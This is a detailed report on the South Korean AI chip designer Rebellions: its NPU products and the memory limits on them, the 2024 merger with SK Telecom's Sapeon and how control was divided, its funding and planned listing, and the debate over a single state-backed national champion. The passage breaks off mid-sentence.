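# Rebellions: Park Sung-hyun, the Sapeon merger and South Korea's sovereign AI chips

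## The company, its founders and its chips

Rebellions is a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models in data centres. Park Sung-hyun and fellow engineers founded it in 2020. It merged in 2024 with Sapeon Korea, the chip affiliate of the mobile operator SK Telecom, and Park still runs the company. Rebellions is fabless, meaning that it pays another firm, Samsung, to manufacture its chips.

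Rebellions has its headquarters in Bundang, a district of Seongnam, just south of Seoul. Some writers, including Peddie in *Rebellions bets on memory-centric AI inference*, place the company in Seoul itself. Rebellions (2024) put a Seoul dateline on its merger announcement, but a dateline shows only where a release was issued, and the company's trade-fair profile, IFA Berlin's *Rebellions Inc*, lists its location only as South Korea. KoreaTechDesk (2025) reported that Rebellions held its fifth-anniversary press day at its headquarters in Seongnam, and Asia Business Daily's *640 Billion Won in Combined Policy and Private Funding* draws on an April 2026 visit to its eight-storey head office in Bundang.

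### A market beside Nvidia's

Training builds an AI model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training up front, but the cost of inference grows with every request. Gordon (2026), in *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea’s sovereign AI push will pay off*, quotes the engineering professor Rakesh Kumar, who calls inference "highly cost-sensitive" and thinks a $2 price difference could decide which AI company a customer picks. Wang (2026), in *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows*, reports that Rebellions is betting that AI agents and commercial services will shift spending from training towards inference.

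Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose parallel chips that Nvidia dominates. A GPU can do many kinds of calculation, but that flexibility requires extra circuitry and power. Rebellions makes neural processing units (NPUs), which handle only the arithmetic of neural networks and are intended to do it with less electricity.

Nvidia's own behaviour is decent evidence that the hope is reasonable. It licensed inference technology from the American startup Groq in late 2025, and in March 2026 it presented a Groq-based inference chip alongside its newest GPU (권, 2026, *'엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나*, iNews24). This also means that Nvidia intends to sell into the same gap. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked the founders of Rebellions whom they were rebelling against, they laughed and told him it was ultimately Nvidia.

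### Founders and managers

Park studied electrical engineering at KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, and earned a doctorate at MIT in 2014. Park then worked at Intel's research labs, designed chips for the Starlink satellite network at SpaceX, and became a vice-president at the bank Morgan Stanley. Published dates for these three jobs differ. Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Japanese Firm Sohbank Sets Sights on Domestic NPU Company*, gives 2016, 2018 and 2020, while The Org's *Sunghyun Park* gives 2014, 2017 and 2018 and adds a job at Samsung Mobile after Intel. The two lists agree if Kim's years mark the end of each job.

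The Starlink work was the most direct preparation for Rebellions, since it also involved designing a chip for a single purpose. The bank probably mattered as well. *Towards the next era of AI*, an early Rebellions slide deck, lists a system for high-frequency trading as the first product on the roadmap. In that market, firms compete to react to prices within fractions of a second. The company's first chip, ION, served high-frequency traders. It drew only 2 to 6 watts, according to the research firm Sacra.

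Oh Jin-wook, cofounder and chief technology officer, had been a lead architect of AI chips at IBM's Watson research centre. Kim Hyo-eun, another cofounder, had been chief product officer at Lunit, a medical AI company, and had experience both building and using deep-learning systems. Both received doctorates from KAIST in 2013. Rebellions had five founders in all, according to Cao in *South Korea’s Nvidia wannabe, AI chip start-up Rebellions, to begin mass production*.

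Besides Park and Oh, the senior managers in 2026 include Shin Sung-kyu, the chief financial officer, and Yoo Chang-hyo. Digital Today (2026) identifies Yoo as head of hardware engineering and chief hardware architect. Marshall Choy is chief business officer, and Jennifer Glore runs product management. Financial News (2026) reported that Choy and Glore both worked at Oracle and then at SambaNova, an American AI chip startup, before Rebellions hired them to help it expand abroad. Rebellions (2025) told investors that it had more than 240 staff in October 2025.

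### ATOM and ATOM-Max

Rebellions has released or announced four main data-centre products since ION. The table gives speeds in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. GDDR6, the memory used in ordinary graphics cards, sits on the board around the chip. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory dies (single pieces of silicon) placed right beside the processor.

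| Product | Manufacturing process | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak rate | Maximum power | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | Samsung 5 nm | 16 GB GDDR6 | 256 GB/s | 32 TFLOPS | 150 W | Image recognition, recommendation, mid-sized language models |
| ATOM-Max | Samsung 5 nm | 64 GB GDDR6 | 1 TB/s | 128 TFLOPS | 350 W | Large-scale inference, including large language models |
| Rebel100 | Samsung 4 nm | 144 GB HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s | 1,024 TFLOPS | 600 W | The largest language models, in servers and racks |
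| R200 (planned) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Rack-scale inference with Nvidia hardware |

The ATOM figures come from a product brief (Rebellions, 2023) in which the company markets the chip for small servers near the user as well as for data centres. An operator can set the chip's power limit from 60 to 150 watts and split one chip among up to 16 separate jobs, which suits a cloud company renting out small slices of hardware.

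Sources disagree about when mass production of ATOM began. Peddie dates it to 2023, but company documents give that as the year the chip launched, which is probably the source of the confusion. Joshi reported in *Rebellions Optimizes Chip For Latency* that the company was still sending out samples and expected production in the second half of 2023. That date seems to have slipped. In March 2024 Cao still described mass production as upcoming, and later that year Verdict reported that it had begun in 2024. The sequence that fits the company's documents is a launch in 2023 and volume production in 2024.

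According to Rebellions (2024), ATOM-Max has four times the memory, bandwidth and peak rate of ATOM, and its maximum power is rather more than twice as high. One server holds up to eight of the cards and draws at most 4.3 kilowatts, according to Rebellions' *ATOM™-Max Server*. Both ATOM and ATOM-Max use GDDR6 memory, which is a real handicap for language models.

### Why memory limits token generation

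A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to combine its current input with nearly all of the model's weights, or with a selected part of them in a "mixture of experts" model. The weights do not fit on the processor. ATOM has 64 megabytes of memory on the die, while a modest model of 8 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. The chip therefore has to stream the weights in from external memory, and it has to do so again for every token because each one depends on the one before.

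With a single user, ATOM can generate at most 32 tokens per second, because it reads 256 gigabytes per second and must read the whole 8-gigabyte model for each token. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations. ATOM is rated at 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would be enough for about 8,000 tokens per second. With one user, its arithmetic units therefore spend more than 99 percent of their time waiting for data.

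Operators partly avoid this by batching. When a weight arrives, the chip applies it to many users' requests before fetching the next one, so fifty users need barely more weight traffic than one. But each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. The chip has to read this cache too, and it grows with the length of the text. Memory capacity therefore limits how many users can share a batch, and bandwidth limits how fast each of them gets an answer. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in other cases, such as very large batches or the initial reading of a long prompt, whose tokens the chip can process together.

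*Rebellions' NPU Leverages Memory-Centric Chiplets* (Hertz, 2026) describes two approaches to memory. Cerebras and Groq keep the model in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor die, but it takes up so much area that a large model needs a great deal of silicon. Rebellions chose HBM, which is slower than SRAM but holds far more. The HBM in Rebel100 has almost five times the bandwidth and a little over twice the capacity of the GDDR6 in ATOM-Max.

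### REBEL, REBEL-Quad, Rebel100 and R200

REBEL, REBEL-Quad and Rebel100 refer to essentially one design. In 2024 Rebellions was promoting its next chip as REBEL. It launched the four-die version as REBEL-Quad in August 2025 and later renamed it Rebel100. The company also uses "Rebel" for the wider family, which includes R200.

"Quad" refers to the processor's four chiplets, smaller dies that work together in one package. Manufacturing equipment cannot print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres, and large dies are wasteful because one defect can ruin the whole die. Rebel100 has four dies of 320 square millimetres each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rebellions details industry's first quad-chiplet AI solution with UCIe interconnects* (2026). Their total area is 1,280 square millimetres, well above the limit for a single die. Each die has its own 36-gigabyte stack of HBM.

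Because the processor is split into four dies, data has to pass between them. Rebellions links the dies through UCIe, an industry standard for such connections, with a delay of about 11 billionths of a second, so that software can treat the four as one processor. When many cores start at once, power demand briefly reaches twice the chip's rating, so the engineers had to stagger the start times and add separate capacitor dies to steady the voltage.

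With memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, the chip could generate at most 69 tokens per second for a single user on a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. Rebellions reports 56.8 tokens per second for a Llama model of that size, according to Tom's Hardware. If the test used one byte per weight, the chip reached over 80 percent of the limit set by its memory bandwidth.

The power rating is less certain than the rest of the specification. In a brief for REBEL, Rebellions (2024) promised the same 1,024 TFLOPS and 144 gigabytes at 350 watts, with availability in June 2025. Rebellions' current product page, *Rebel100™*, lists up to 600 watts. That lowers peak computing per watt from 2.9 TFLOPS to 1.7, which is still above ATOM-Max's figure of less than 0.4. Peddie's figure of 300 watts looks out of date. Hertz describes RebelRack as a cabinet of 32 accelerators within roughly 5 to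 7 kilowatts, which is also hard to reconcile with the chip's rating, because 32 chips at 600 watts would need 19 kilowatts before counting anything else in the cabinet.

Chiplets also give Rebellions some protection against a change in AI models. Park told Hertz that the design is a bet of "about 75 percent" on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with some room left for other architectures. If a new need arises, Rebellions might be able to add a die beside the existing ones instead of redesigning the whole chip. Rebellions has announced two such extensions, REBEL-IO for connecting many accelerators and REBEL-CPU for adding a general-purpose processor.

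R200 is Rebellions' next-generation chip. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Rebellions plans to connect it to Nvidia's racks under an agreement that also involves SK Telecom. De Looper (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* that R200's specifications were still undisclosed, so there is no basis yet for comparing it with Rebel100.

### Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt

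Park told Gordon that Rebellions focuses on a single metric for its hardware, "Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt." The company's software is part of the reason. Developers have long written for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming system, and that habit keeps them on Nvidia's chips. Rebellions instead builds on open tools such as PyTorch, which Park says reduces performance by 5 to 10 percent. This makes it easy for customers to switch to Rebellions but also to leave, so its chips have to win on running costs. Park is aiming for efficiency two to three times better than competitors'.

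To calculate the measure, one divides a server's output by its price and then by its power draw. Here are two imaginary servers, with invented numbers throughout:

| | Tokens per second | Price | Power | Tokens per second, per million dollars, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 10,000 | $300,000 | 10 kW | 3,333 |
| Server B | 6,000 | $150,000 | 5 kW | 8,000 |

Server B is slower but scores 2.4 times as high, largely because the score favours smaller servers. Two identical servers have twice the output, price and power of one, so together they score half as much, although the hardware is no worse. A fair comparison needs equal output. Three of server A produce 30,000 tokens per second, cost $900,000 and draw 30 kilowatts. Five of server B produce the same output, cost $750,000 and draw 25 kilowatts, so server B's score is then only 1.44 times as high.

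Even that overstates what most buyers would save. If both servers run at full load for four years and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost about 27 cents on server A and 22 cents on server B, counting only purchase and electricity. That is a saving of roughly 17 percent. Park also used cost per token when he told Hertz that customers care how many dollars a thousand tokens cost. Power use matters separately where a data centre cannot get more power at any price. With a limit of 30 kilowatts, the operator could run three of server A for 30,000 tokens per second, or six of server B for 36,000.

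## The Sapeon merger and control of the merged company

Sapeon Korea began in 2016 as a research team inside SK Telecom, which later spun it off. In 2020 it released what SK Telecom calls South Korea's first AI chip for data centres, and in November 2023 it unveiled an inference chip, the X330. It was also trying to sell chips for self-driving cars and for computing close to the user. Its business therefore overlapped heavily with Rebellions'.

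SK Telecom controlled Sapeon through a 62.5 percent stake in SAPEON Inc., an American holding company that owned all of Sapeon Korea, according to SK Telecom's *FY2024 Audit Report(Consolidated)* (2025). Sapeon's other backers included the memory-chip maker SK hynix and the investment company SK Square, which both belong to the same business group as SK Telecom.

### The reasons for merging

On 12 June 2024, SK Telecom and Rebellions announced a plan to merge Sapeon and Rebellions. In their joint statement, SK Telecom's *사피온-리벨리온 합병해 대한민국 AI반도체 총력전 나선다* (2024), they said they wanted one company to represent South Korea in the global contest over AI infrastructure, and they thought the country had two or three years to win a place in the market. They also hoped to compete better by pooling their engineering experience.

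Economies of scale were another motive, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rebellion Completes Merger with Sapion... Becomes a 1 Trillion Won Unicorn Company*. Designing a chip and writing its software costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand units or a million, so two companies with rival chips pay for most of that work twice. But a merged company saves that money only if it stops developing one of the two product lines.

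More surprisingly, SK gave up the management even though it was by far the larger party. In their joint statement, the companies explained this by saying that a startup can react faster than a large company in the processor market, and that Rebellions had already shown it could grow. SK Telecom would stay on as a strategic investor, expecting business benefits as well as a financial return. Its chief executive at the time, Ryu Young-sang, described AI chips as a key part of the "AI value chain" it was building, in the company's *SAPEON Korea and Rebellions Sign Definitive Merger Agreement*. Park presented the deal as a way to extend South Korea's strength in memory chips to processors.

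Ryu and Park signed the final agreement on 16 August, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sapeon-Rebellion Sign Definitive Merger Agreement at 1 to 2.4 Corporate Valuation Ratio*, and the companies announced it two days later. They completed the merger on 2 December, within the deadline they had set in June.

### How the companies divided the shares

The two sides agreed that Rebellions was worth 2.4 times as much as Sapeon. If Sapeon Korea had 1,000 shares before the merger, it would issue 2,400 new shares to Rebellions' shareholders in exchange for their old ones. Rebellions' shareholders would then own 2,400 of the 3,400 shares, or 70.6 percent, and Sapeon's shareholders would own 29.4 percent.

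Earlier valuations implied a larger stake for SK. Evertiq's *AI chipmakers Rebellions, Sapeon sign formal merger deal* gives valuations of 900 billion won for Rebellions and 550 billion for Sapeon. That is a ratio of 1.64 to 1, which would have given Rebellions' shareholders 62 percent of the merged company and Sapeon's 38 percent. The agreed ratio gave Sapeon's shareholders about 8.5 percentage points less, a difference worth roughly 110 billion won at the 1.3 trillion won valuation that Asia Business Daily reported on completion.

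The negotiators seem to have marked Sapeon down and left Rebellions' valuation roughly where it was. Dividing the 1.3 trillion won figure at 2.4 to 1 gives 918 billion won for Rebellions and 382 billion for Sapeon. The first amount is close to Rebellions' 880 billion won valuation in the June statement, and the second is 30 percent below Sapeon's earlier valuation.

They may have found weaknesses when they examined Sapeon's business between June and August. SK may also have accepted a smaller share so that Park's team would run its chip business. The companies said only that the ratio reflected their "corporate values and assets". Startup valuations are rough in any case, because investors in a funding round often buy shares with special protections, and the headline figure applies the price of those shares to the whole company.

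### The sale that kept SK from being the largest shareholder

Rebellions' shareholders together held a large majority, but they included many outside investors as well as Park and the other managers. SK's 29.4 percent was effectively a single block, and a block of that size can be enough to control a company if the other shares are widely spread. SK Inc., the group's parent company, owns only 30.57 percent of SK Telecom, yet SK Telecom identifies it as the "ultimate controlling entity".

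In the merger agreement, SK Telecom, SK hynix and SK Square promised to sell 3 percent before the merger closed, so that Rebellions' managers would be the largest shareholder. The joint Korean announcement, SK Telecom's *대한민국 대표 AI 반도체 기업 연내 출범 사피온-리벨리온 합병 본계약 체결* (2024), adds that the main shareholders, including the managers of both companies, would not sell shares for a certain period without the other side's consent. In June, SK Telecom was still promising "no stock sales by existing shareholders", according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Subsidiary Sapion to Merge with Rebellion*.

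In its English announcement, Rebellions (2024) wrote that the managers would be "majority shareholders" and that the SK companies would sell 3 percent of their Sapeon shares. In the Korean version, the managers would become the largest shareholder, which requires much less than a majority, and the 3 percent is a share of the merged company.

SK Telecom's accounts provide a check on the second point. Selling 3 percent of their Sapeon shares would have reduced the SK companies' stake in the merged company by only 0.9 percentage points, to 28.5 percent. Selling 3 percent of the merged company would have left them with 26.4 percent. SK Telecom reported a stake of 26.1 percent at the end of 2024, so the Korean version is almost certainly right. If the SK companies count as one shareholder, Rebellions' managers needed to hold just over 26 percent between them to be the largest.

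The accounts also confirm that SK gave up control. SK Telecom stopped treating the company as a subsidiary in 2024, citing "loss of control". It now lists Rebellions as an associate, the accounting term for a company that an investor can influence but not direct.

### Why Sapeon survived on paper

Sapeon Korea, an SK subsidiary, was the legal entity that survived the merger, and it took the name Rebellions. The legal entity that Park and the other founders set up in 2020 ceased to exist. SK Telecom's accounts list the merged company as "Rebellions Inc. (Formerly, SAPEON Korea Inc.)".

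The companies chose the name Rebellions because Rebellions' managers would run the business, but they did not explain in their announcements why they kept Sapeon's legal entity. Companies often make this choice for tax reasons or to avoid transferring contracts, and similar reasons may apply here. The choice of entity had little effect on control, because voting power depends on how many shares each side receives, and Rebellions' side received more than two-thirds.

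### Sapeon's people and products after the merger

Park became the sole chief executive and planned to spend the first three months combining the two organisations. In its completion announcement, Rebellions promised to join "the agility of a startup with the robust systems of a larger organization". The announcement included product plans for ATOM and REBEL but did not mention the X330 or any other Sapeon chip, and Rebellions has since built its data-centre range on its own two designs. The aim may have been to stop paying for two product lines. Sapeon's engineers probably moved to working on their former competitor's chips.

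It is hard to tell whether the merger made Rebellions faster. In August 2024 the companies shortened their estimate of South Korea's window of opportunity to about two years and planned to present REBEL by the end of 2024. The four-chiplet version did not launch until August 2025. In April 2026 the company was still planning to release RebelCard, a card carrying the new chip, in the third quarter of that year. Integrating the two companies could have caused some of the delay, but so could the chip's design, which was far more complex than ATOM's.

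Rebellions' staff total does not show how many employees came from Sapeon. At least one senior figure, former Sapeon chief technology officer Chung Moo-kyoung, went elsewhere and founded Dnotitia. Prosecutors have charged Chung and two others at Dnotitia with leaking core technology, including chip designs and source code worth 28 billion won, while they worked at Sapeon. The trial was still under way in August 2026, according to *리벨리온, '초기 투자사' KB증권과 IPO 완주한다…한투는 결별* (전, 2026). Rebellions is also in a legal dispute with Dnotitia over the alleged leak.

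SK Telecom has become a test customer as well as a shareholder. In June 2025 it was testing ATOM servers in services such as phone-call summaries and spam filtering, and it hoped to move these services to ATOM-Max within the year, according to SK Telecom's *SKT, 리벨리온과 ‘국산 AI 생태계’ 구축 나선다* (2025). Rebellions also joined the consortium behind A.X K1, a very large language model that SK Telecom presented in December 2025. In April 2026 the two companies agreed with the British chip designer Arm to develop an inference server that combines Arm's processor with RebelCard. SK Telecom's *SKT, 'CPU+NPU' AI 서버 설루션 개발 AI 데이터센터 경쟁력 강화 나선다* (2026) describes a plan to test the server in SK Telecom's data centres.

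These arrangements give Rebellions a large operator willing to run its hardware in real services, which chip startups often lack. But because SK Telecom is a shareholder and gains if Rebellions succeeds, they are weaker evidence that the chips are competitive than an order from a company with no stake in Rebellions would be.

### KT's position

KT, an important early investor in Rebellions, backed the merger even though it competes with SK Telecom in the mobile market. KT's group had invested 66.5 billion won in Rebellions, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Featured Stock] SV Inbe, 52-Week High*. According to the June statement, KT supported the merger because it wanted to secure the country's technological independence and create a world-class AI chip company.

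The agreement diluted the stakes of all shareholders in the old Rebellions, including KT. A 10 percent stake would have become about 7.1 percent. KT now shared ownership with its rival SK Telecom, which had much closer commercial ties to the company than an ordinary investor would. The terms kept Park's team in charge, which probably made this easier for KT to accept, since it would have had good reason to object to a chip supplier controlled by SK Telecom.

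Rebellions still named KT among its backers in December 2024. In July 2026, *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* (황, 2026) listed only some of the company's investors, so KT's absence from the list does not show that it has sold its shares.

### Funding and valuation

By August 2024 the original Rebellions had raised about 300 billion won (more than $225 million). Besides KT, its investors included Pavilion Capital, owned by Singapore's state investment company Temasek, and Wa'ed Ventures, the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Data Center Dynamics reported that Wa'ed contributed $15 million. The investment gave Rebellions a connection to Saudi Arabia, one of the foreign markets it named as a target after the merger.

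Arm and Samsung later invested in the company too. Arm works with it on the joint server project, and Samsung manufactures its chips.

Rebellions raised its largest round in March 2026, taking in $400 million at a valuation of about $2.34 billion. The National Growth Fund, a South Korean public-private fund, supplied 250 billion won. The fund's investment was the first direct one under the K-Nvidia project, the government's programme to build up domestic AI chip companies. It made Rebellions central to a dispute over whether the state should favour one chipmaker.

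| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | KT group's investment to date: 66.5 billion won | 880 billion won, Rebellions alone |
| August 2024 | Total to date: about 300 billion won | More than 1 trillion won expected after the merger |
| December 2024 | Merger by exchange of shares | 1.3 trillion won, merged company |
| March 2026 | $400 million, including 250 billion won from the National Growth Fund | $2.34 billion |

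At an exchange rate of roughly 1,500 won to the dollar, the March valuation is about 3.5 trillion won, or 2.7 times the figure at the merger. Part of that increase may be the new cash, because a valuation can include the money raised in the round. The National Growth Fund contributed around $167 million, about two-fifths of the round. Assuming it bought new shares at the same price as the other investors, it received about 7 percent of the company if the valuation includes the new money, and 6 percent if it does not.

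### Who owns the company

The most reliable figure for any large shareholder's stake is still the 26.1 percent that SK Telecom reported for the end of 2024. This is probably the combined stake of the SK companies, because SK Telecom's accounts include everything SAPEON Inc. owns, even though SK Telecom owns only 62.5 percent of SAPEON Inc. If SAPEON Inc. held all of these Rebellions shares, SK Telecom's own economic interest was about 16 percent, and the rest of the 26.1 percent belonged to SAPEON Inc.'s other shareholders.

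SK Telecom carried the stake in its books at 298.3 billion won, which implies about 1.14 trillion won for all of Rebellions. That is below the 1.3 trillion won valuation, but the book value of an associate changes with the associate's profits and losses, not with the price a new investor would pay.

SK's percentage has almost certainly fallen since. The March 2026 round alone would have reduced it from 26.1 percent to about 22 percent, unless the SK companies bought new shares. Other share issues after the merger would have lowered it further. The managers' percentage would have fallen in the same way, so the promise that they would be the largest shareholder at the merger does not prove that they still are. The board's membership remains to be established, as does any right of SK Telecom or the National Growth Fund to appoint directors.

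### The planned stock market listing

Rebellions intends to list on Kospi, South Korea's main stock market, in the first half of 2027. Park told Reuters in July 2026 that the Korean market was the priority. The company planned to finish its paperwork by the end of 2026 and then choose between the first and second quarters, depending on market conditions. A US listing could follow through American depositary receipts, which trade on a US exchange and represent shares in a foreign company. Park pointed to SK hynix, which was pursuing the same route.

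Samsung Securities is the lead bank. 황 also named JPMorgan. By August 2026, Rebellions had replaced another bank, Korea Investment & Securities, with KB Securities because of the dispute over Sapeon's technology. Korea Investment had agreed to lead Dnotitia's listing, and a bank that prepares a listing sees the company's confidential technical and financial information. KB Securities does not have that conflict, but as an early investor in Rebellions it would benefit from a high share price. An industry source told 전 that regulators had become more cautious about new listings and that Rebellions preferred not to rush.

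Some investors have been trying to profit from Rebellions indirectly. Shares in SV Investment, a Rebellions backer, rose by more than 14 percent in early trading on the day after the merger announcement. *비투엔, 리벨리온 IPO에 투자자산 주목* (양, 2026) describes a less direct investment by the data company B2EN, which put 10 billion won into a private fund in 2024. The fund's AI chip investment has since become a holding in Rebellions. A listing would let the public buy shares directly and give early backers a way to sell.

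Issuing new shares would also weaken the existing shareholders' hold on Rebellions. If the new shares made up 15 percent of the enlarged company, for example, a 22 percent stake would fall to 18.7 percent. Early investors could also change the balance by selling their shares once any restrictions on selling expire. Park's team could still run the company with well under half of the votes, but it would depend more on the support of other large shareholders, especially SK.

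Disclosure would improve in any case. To sell shares to the public in South Korea, Rebellions must file a document setting out its finances, directors and main shareholders. After the listing, it must publish regular reports, and investors who hold 5 percent or more must declare their stakes. A listing of depositary receipts on a US exchange would add American reporting rules. Outsiders could then see whether the managers are still the largest shareholder and how much of the company's revenue comes from SK.

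## One national champion or several chipmakers

Park told Gordon that the South Korean government did not want several AI chip firms competing and decided, "We need one champion." By his account, officials chose Rebellions, asked SK hynix and Samsung to help it, and asked SK Telecom and KT to buy its chips. That would make Rebellions a national champion, a company that the state singles out for capital, partners and customers so that it can compete abroad.

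The government's published policy is to support several chipmakers. Its K-Nvidia project aims to produce five global AI chip unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) by 2030. The National Growth Fund has approved more money for FuriosaAI, Rebellions' main domestic rival, than for Rebellions.

### The argument for concentration

"AI requires huge capital and huge talent," Park said, and the sums being raised make this credible. FuriosaAI is raising about 800 billion won to mass-produce its current chip and develop the next one. Rebellions raised at least 600 billion won in March 2026 for similar purposes. Both companies design inference chips for data centres, so merging them would offer the same economies of scale that were behind the Sapeon merger, and the combined company could spend about 1.4 trillion won on a single product line.

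Engineers may be scarcer than money. Rebellions, FuriosaAI, DeepX, Mobilint and HyperAccel have each developed their own compiler, the program that translates an AI model into instructions for a chip, 권 reports. Each has also built other software tools, and all five need people with the same rare skills. Rebellions alone had about 300 employees in spring 2026 and planned to double its workforce, according to Lee.

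Backing one chipmaker could also help it with suppliers and customers. Each Rebel100 needs four stacks of HBM, which much larger chip companies are also trying to buy, so it helps to have a memory maker as a shareholder. Large customers want a long record of heavy use before they order. If SK Telecom and KT spread their trials over five Korean chips, each chip will take far longer to build that record. Park thinks Rebellions' backers make it "more powerful compared to any other player in the United ...".

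FuriosaAI's chief executive, Baek Jun-ho, accepts part of this reasoning. He told a National Assembly forum on 10 September 2026 that AI chips require economies of scale and a great deal of research, according to 권's (2026) *"엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*.

The argument for a single national champion is weaker on capital than on talent or customers. The National Growth Fund plans to supply 50 trillion won to AI and semiconductors over five years, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC and MSIT hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry* (2026). That money also has to cover data centres and other projects. But five funding rounds as large as FuriosaAI's would cost 4 trillion won, of which the state would pay about half, so South Korea can evidently afford more than one chip designer.

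The five companies' work also overlaps only in part. DeepX makes low-power chips for devices, including a water purifier that makes coffee on voice command, so merging it with Rebellions would save relatively little. The expensive overlap is mainly between Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and to some extent HyperAccel, which is also developing a data-centre chip.

### How the state divides its money

The K-Nvidia project grew out of an AI chip strategy that the science ministry published in December 2025. The ministry proposed the project to the Financial Services Commission, which made it one of the National Growth Fund's first seven large projects, according to Digital Today. On 17 March 2026 the two bodies met the heads of all five chipmakers. At that meeting, a ministry official called for "concentrated investment" in the domestic NPU industry as a whole. SK Telecom's *SKT-과기부, 국산 NPU 활용 현장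 점검* (2026) gives the target as five unicorns. Rebellions and FuriosaAI were already unicorns, so the target implies at least three more.

The fund approved an investment in Rebellions nine days after the meeting and one in its rival, FuriosaAI, in May. Digital Today reported the terms for Rebellions, and its *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI* gives the equivalent figures for FuriosaAI.

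| | Rebellions | FuriosaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 26 March 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| National Growth Fund | 250 billion won | 370 billion won |
| State-owned Korea Development Bank | 50 billion won | 30 billion won |
| Private investors | 300 billion won | 400 billion won (planned) |
| Valuation before the investment | About 2.7 trillion won | About 3 trillion won |
| Revenue in 2025 | 32 billion won | 5.7 billion won |

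Public money makes up half of each round because the fund waits until a company has lined up enough private capital and then considers adding nearly as much again. Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Poised for Direct Equity Investment in 'K-Nvidia' Puriosa AI* quotes an anonymous financial-sector source who said that Rebellions came first largely because its funding round closed earlier, not because its technology was better. FuriosaAI's larger award two months later fits that explanation.

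Park's account therefore describes the fund poorly. It better fits the Sapeon merger, which combined two chipmakers into one with support from both SK and KT. Officials may also have privately asked Samsung and SK to help Rebellions. But the government has shown interest in FuriosaAI for some time. Lee Jae-myung, now South Korea's president, visited FuriosaAI as a candidate in April 2025 and called it a company that gives the public hope.

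By April 2026, investors were also discussing valuations of several hundred billion won for other chipmakers, including DeepX, HyperAccel and Mobilint, according to *韓 AI반도체 유니콘 레이스* (Electronic Times, 2026). *AI 유니콘 6곳서 20곳으로...정부, 사업화·공공구매 지원* (오, 2026) reports that in November the government set a separate target of 20 AI unicorns of all kinds by 2030, up from six.

### FuriosaAI and the case for several companies

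Meta reportedly offered to buy FuriosaAI for about 1.2 trillion won in March 2025. Baek turned it down. About 14 months later, FuriosaAI was raising money at a valuation two and a half times that offer, according to Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026).

Meta's offer is good evidence that FuriosaAI's technology or engineers were worth having, because an American company had no patriotic reason to buy a Korean chipmaker. FuriosaAI's refusal is weaker evidence that a chipmaker can manage without the state. Korea Development Bank has been a major investor in the company since one of its earliest funding rounds, and public money is supposed to supply half of its new round. The higher valuation also came in a round the state had promised to support.

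Still, the episode weakens Park's argument about talent. If the government had reserved its money for Rebellions, FuriosaAI might have had to sell, and its engineers would then have worked for Meta. A merger does not guarantee that a champion keeps everyone either. Sapeon's former technology chief went on to found another company.

Backing several firms also protects the state against choosing badly. Officials have to commit money before they know which chip will work, arrive on time and sell. FuriosaAI began producing its second-generation chip, RNGD, in January 2026, with a first batch of 4,000 cards. *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지…K-팹리스, 실제 공급 늘린다* (권, 2026) reported that Rebel100 was still awaiting release in mid-September. If the government had backed only Rebellions, it would have had no new data-centre chip for most of the year.

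The fund has some protection against losses on Rebellions because it bought redeemable convertible preferred shares, which it can turn into ordinary shares or, under certain conditions, hand back for cash. But the right to a refund is worth little if the company fails after spending the money. Gordon says sovereign AI could end up as an "expensive also-ran", with less capable models and chips than those available abroad.

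A champion might also become complacent or charge too much. That danger is limited as long as Korean companies can buy from Nvidia, since Rebellions has to compete with Nvidia whether or not it has a domestic rival. The danger grows if the state pushes customers towards Korean chips. In September 2026 Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy committee, proposed a policy close to this, under which the state would help data-centre operators with power, land and tax breaks and require them in return to adopt Korean chips and servers, according to 최 (2026), in *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*.

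Ha argues that a country keeps little of the value if it merely rents out data centres to foreign technology companies. But foreign customers would learn very little about the chips from orders placed under such a rule. The same problem arises in Park's version of events, in which the government asks SK Telecom and KT to become customers. If there must be such a rule, having two or more Korean suppliers would at least preserve some competition for the orders.

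### What the chipmakers want from the state

At the forum on 10 September, Park said that demonstration projects mattered most. Rebellions needs chances to handle real traffic over long periods so that it can build a record to show customers abroad. These trials are more useful than laboratory tests because they reveal how often servers fail, how much work it takes to move software to the new chips and how much the electricity costs. They are also a better use of public money than guaranteed orders, as long as the operator can stop using a chip that performs badly.

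Park also asked the government to change how it buys computing for projects such as the National AI Computing Centre. If a tender copies the specifications of a particular foreign GPU, an NPU may not qualify even if it could do the job. Park wants officials to compare the actual performance of any "AI accelerator" instead. That is a sensible test, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of one champion, because FuriosaAI and HyperAccel could bid on the same terms.

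Baek wanted the state to go further and create a market by deploying Korean chips on a large scale. Other companies asked for help with exports and production:

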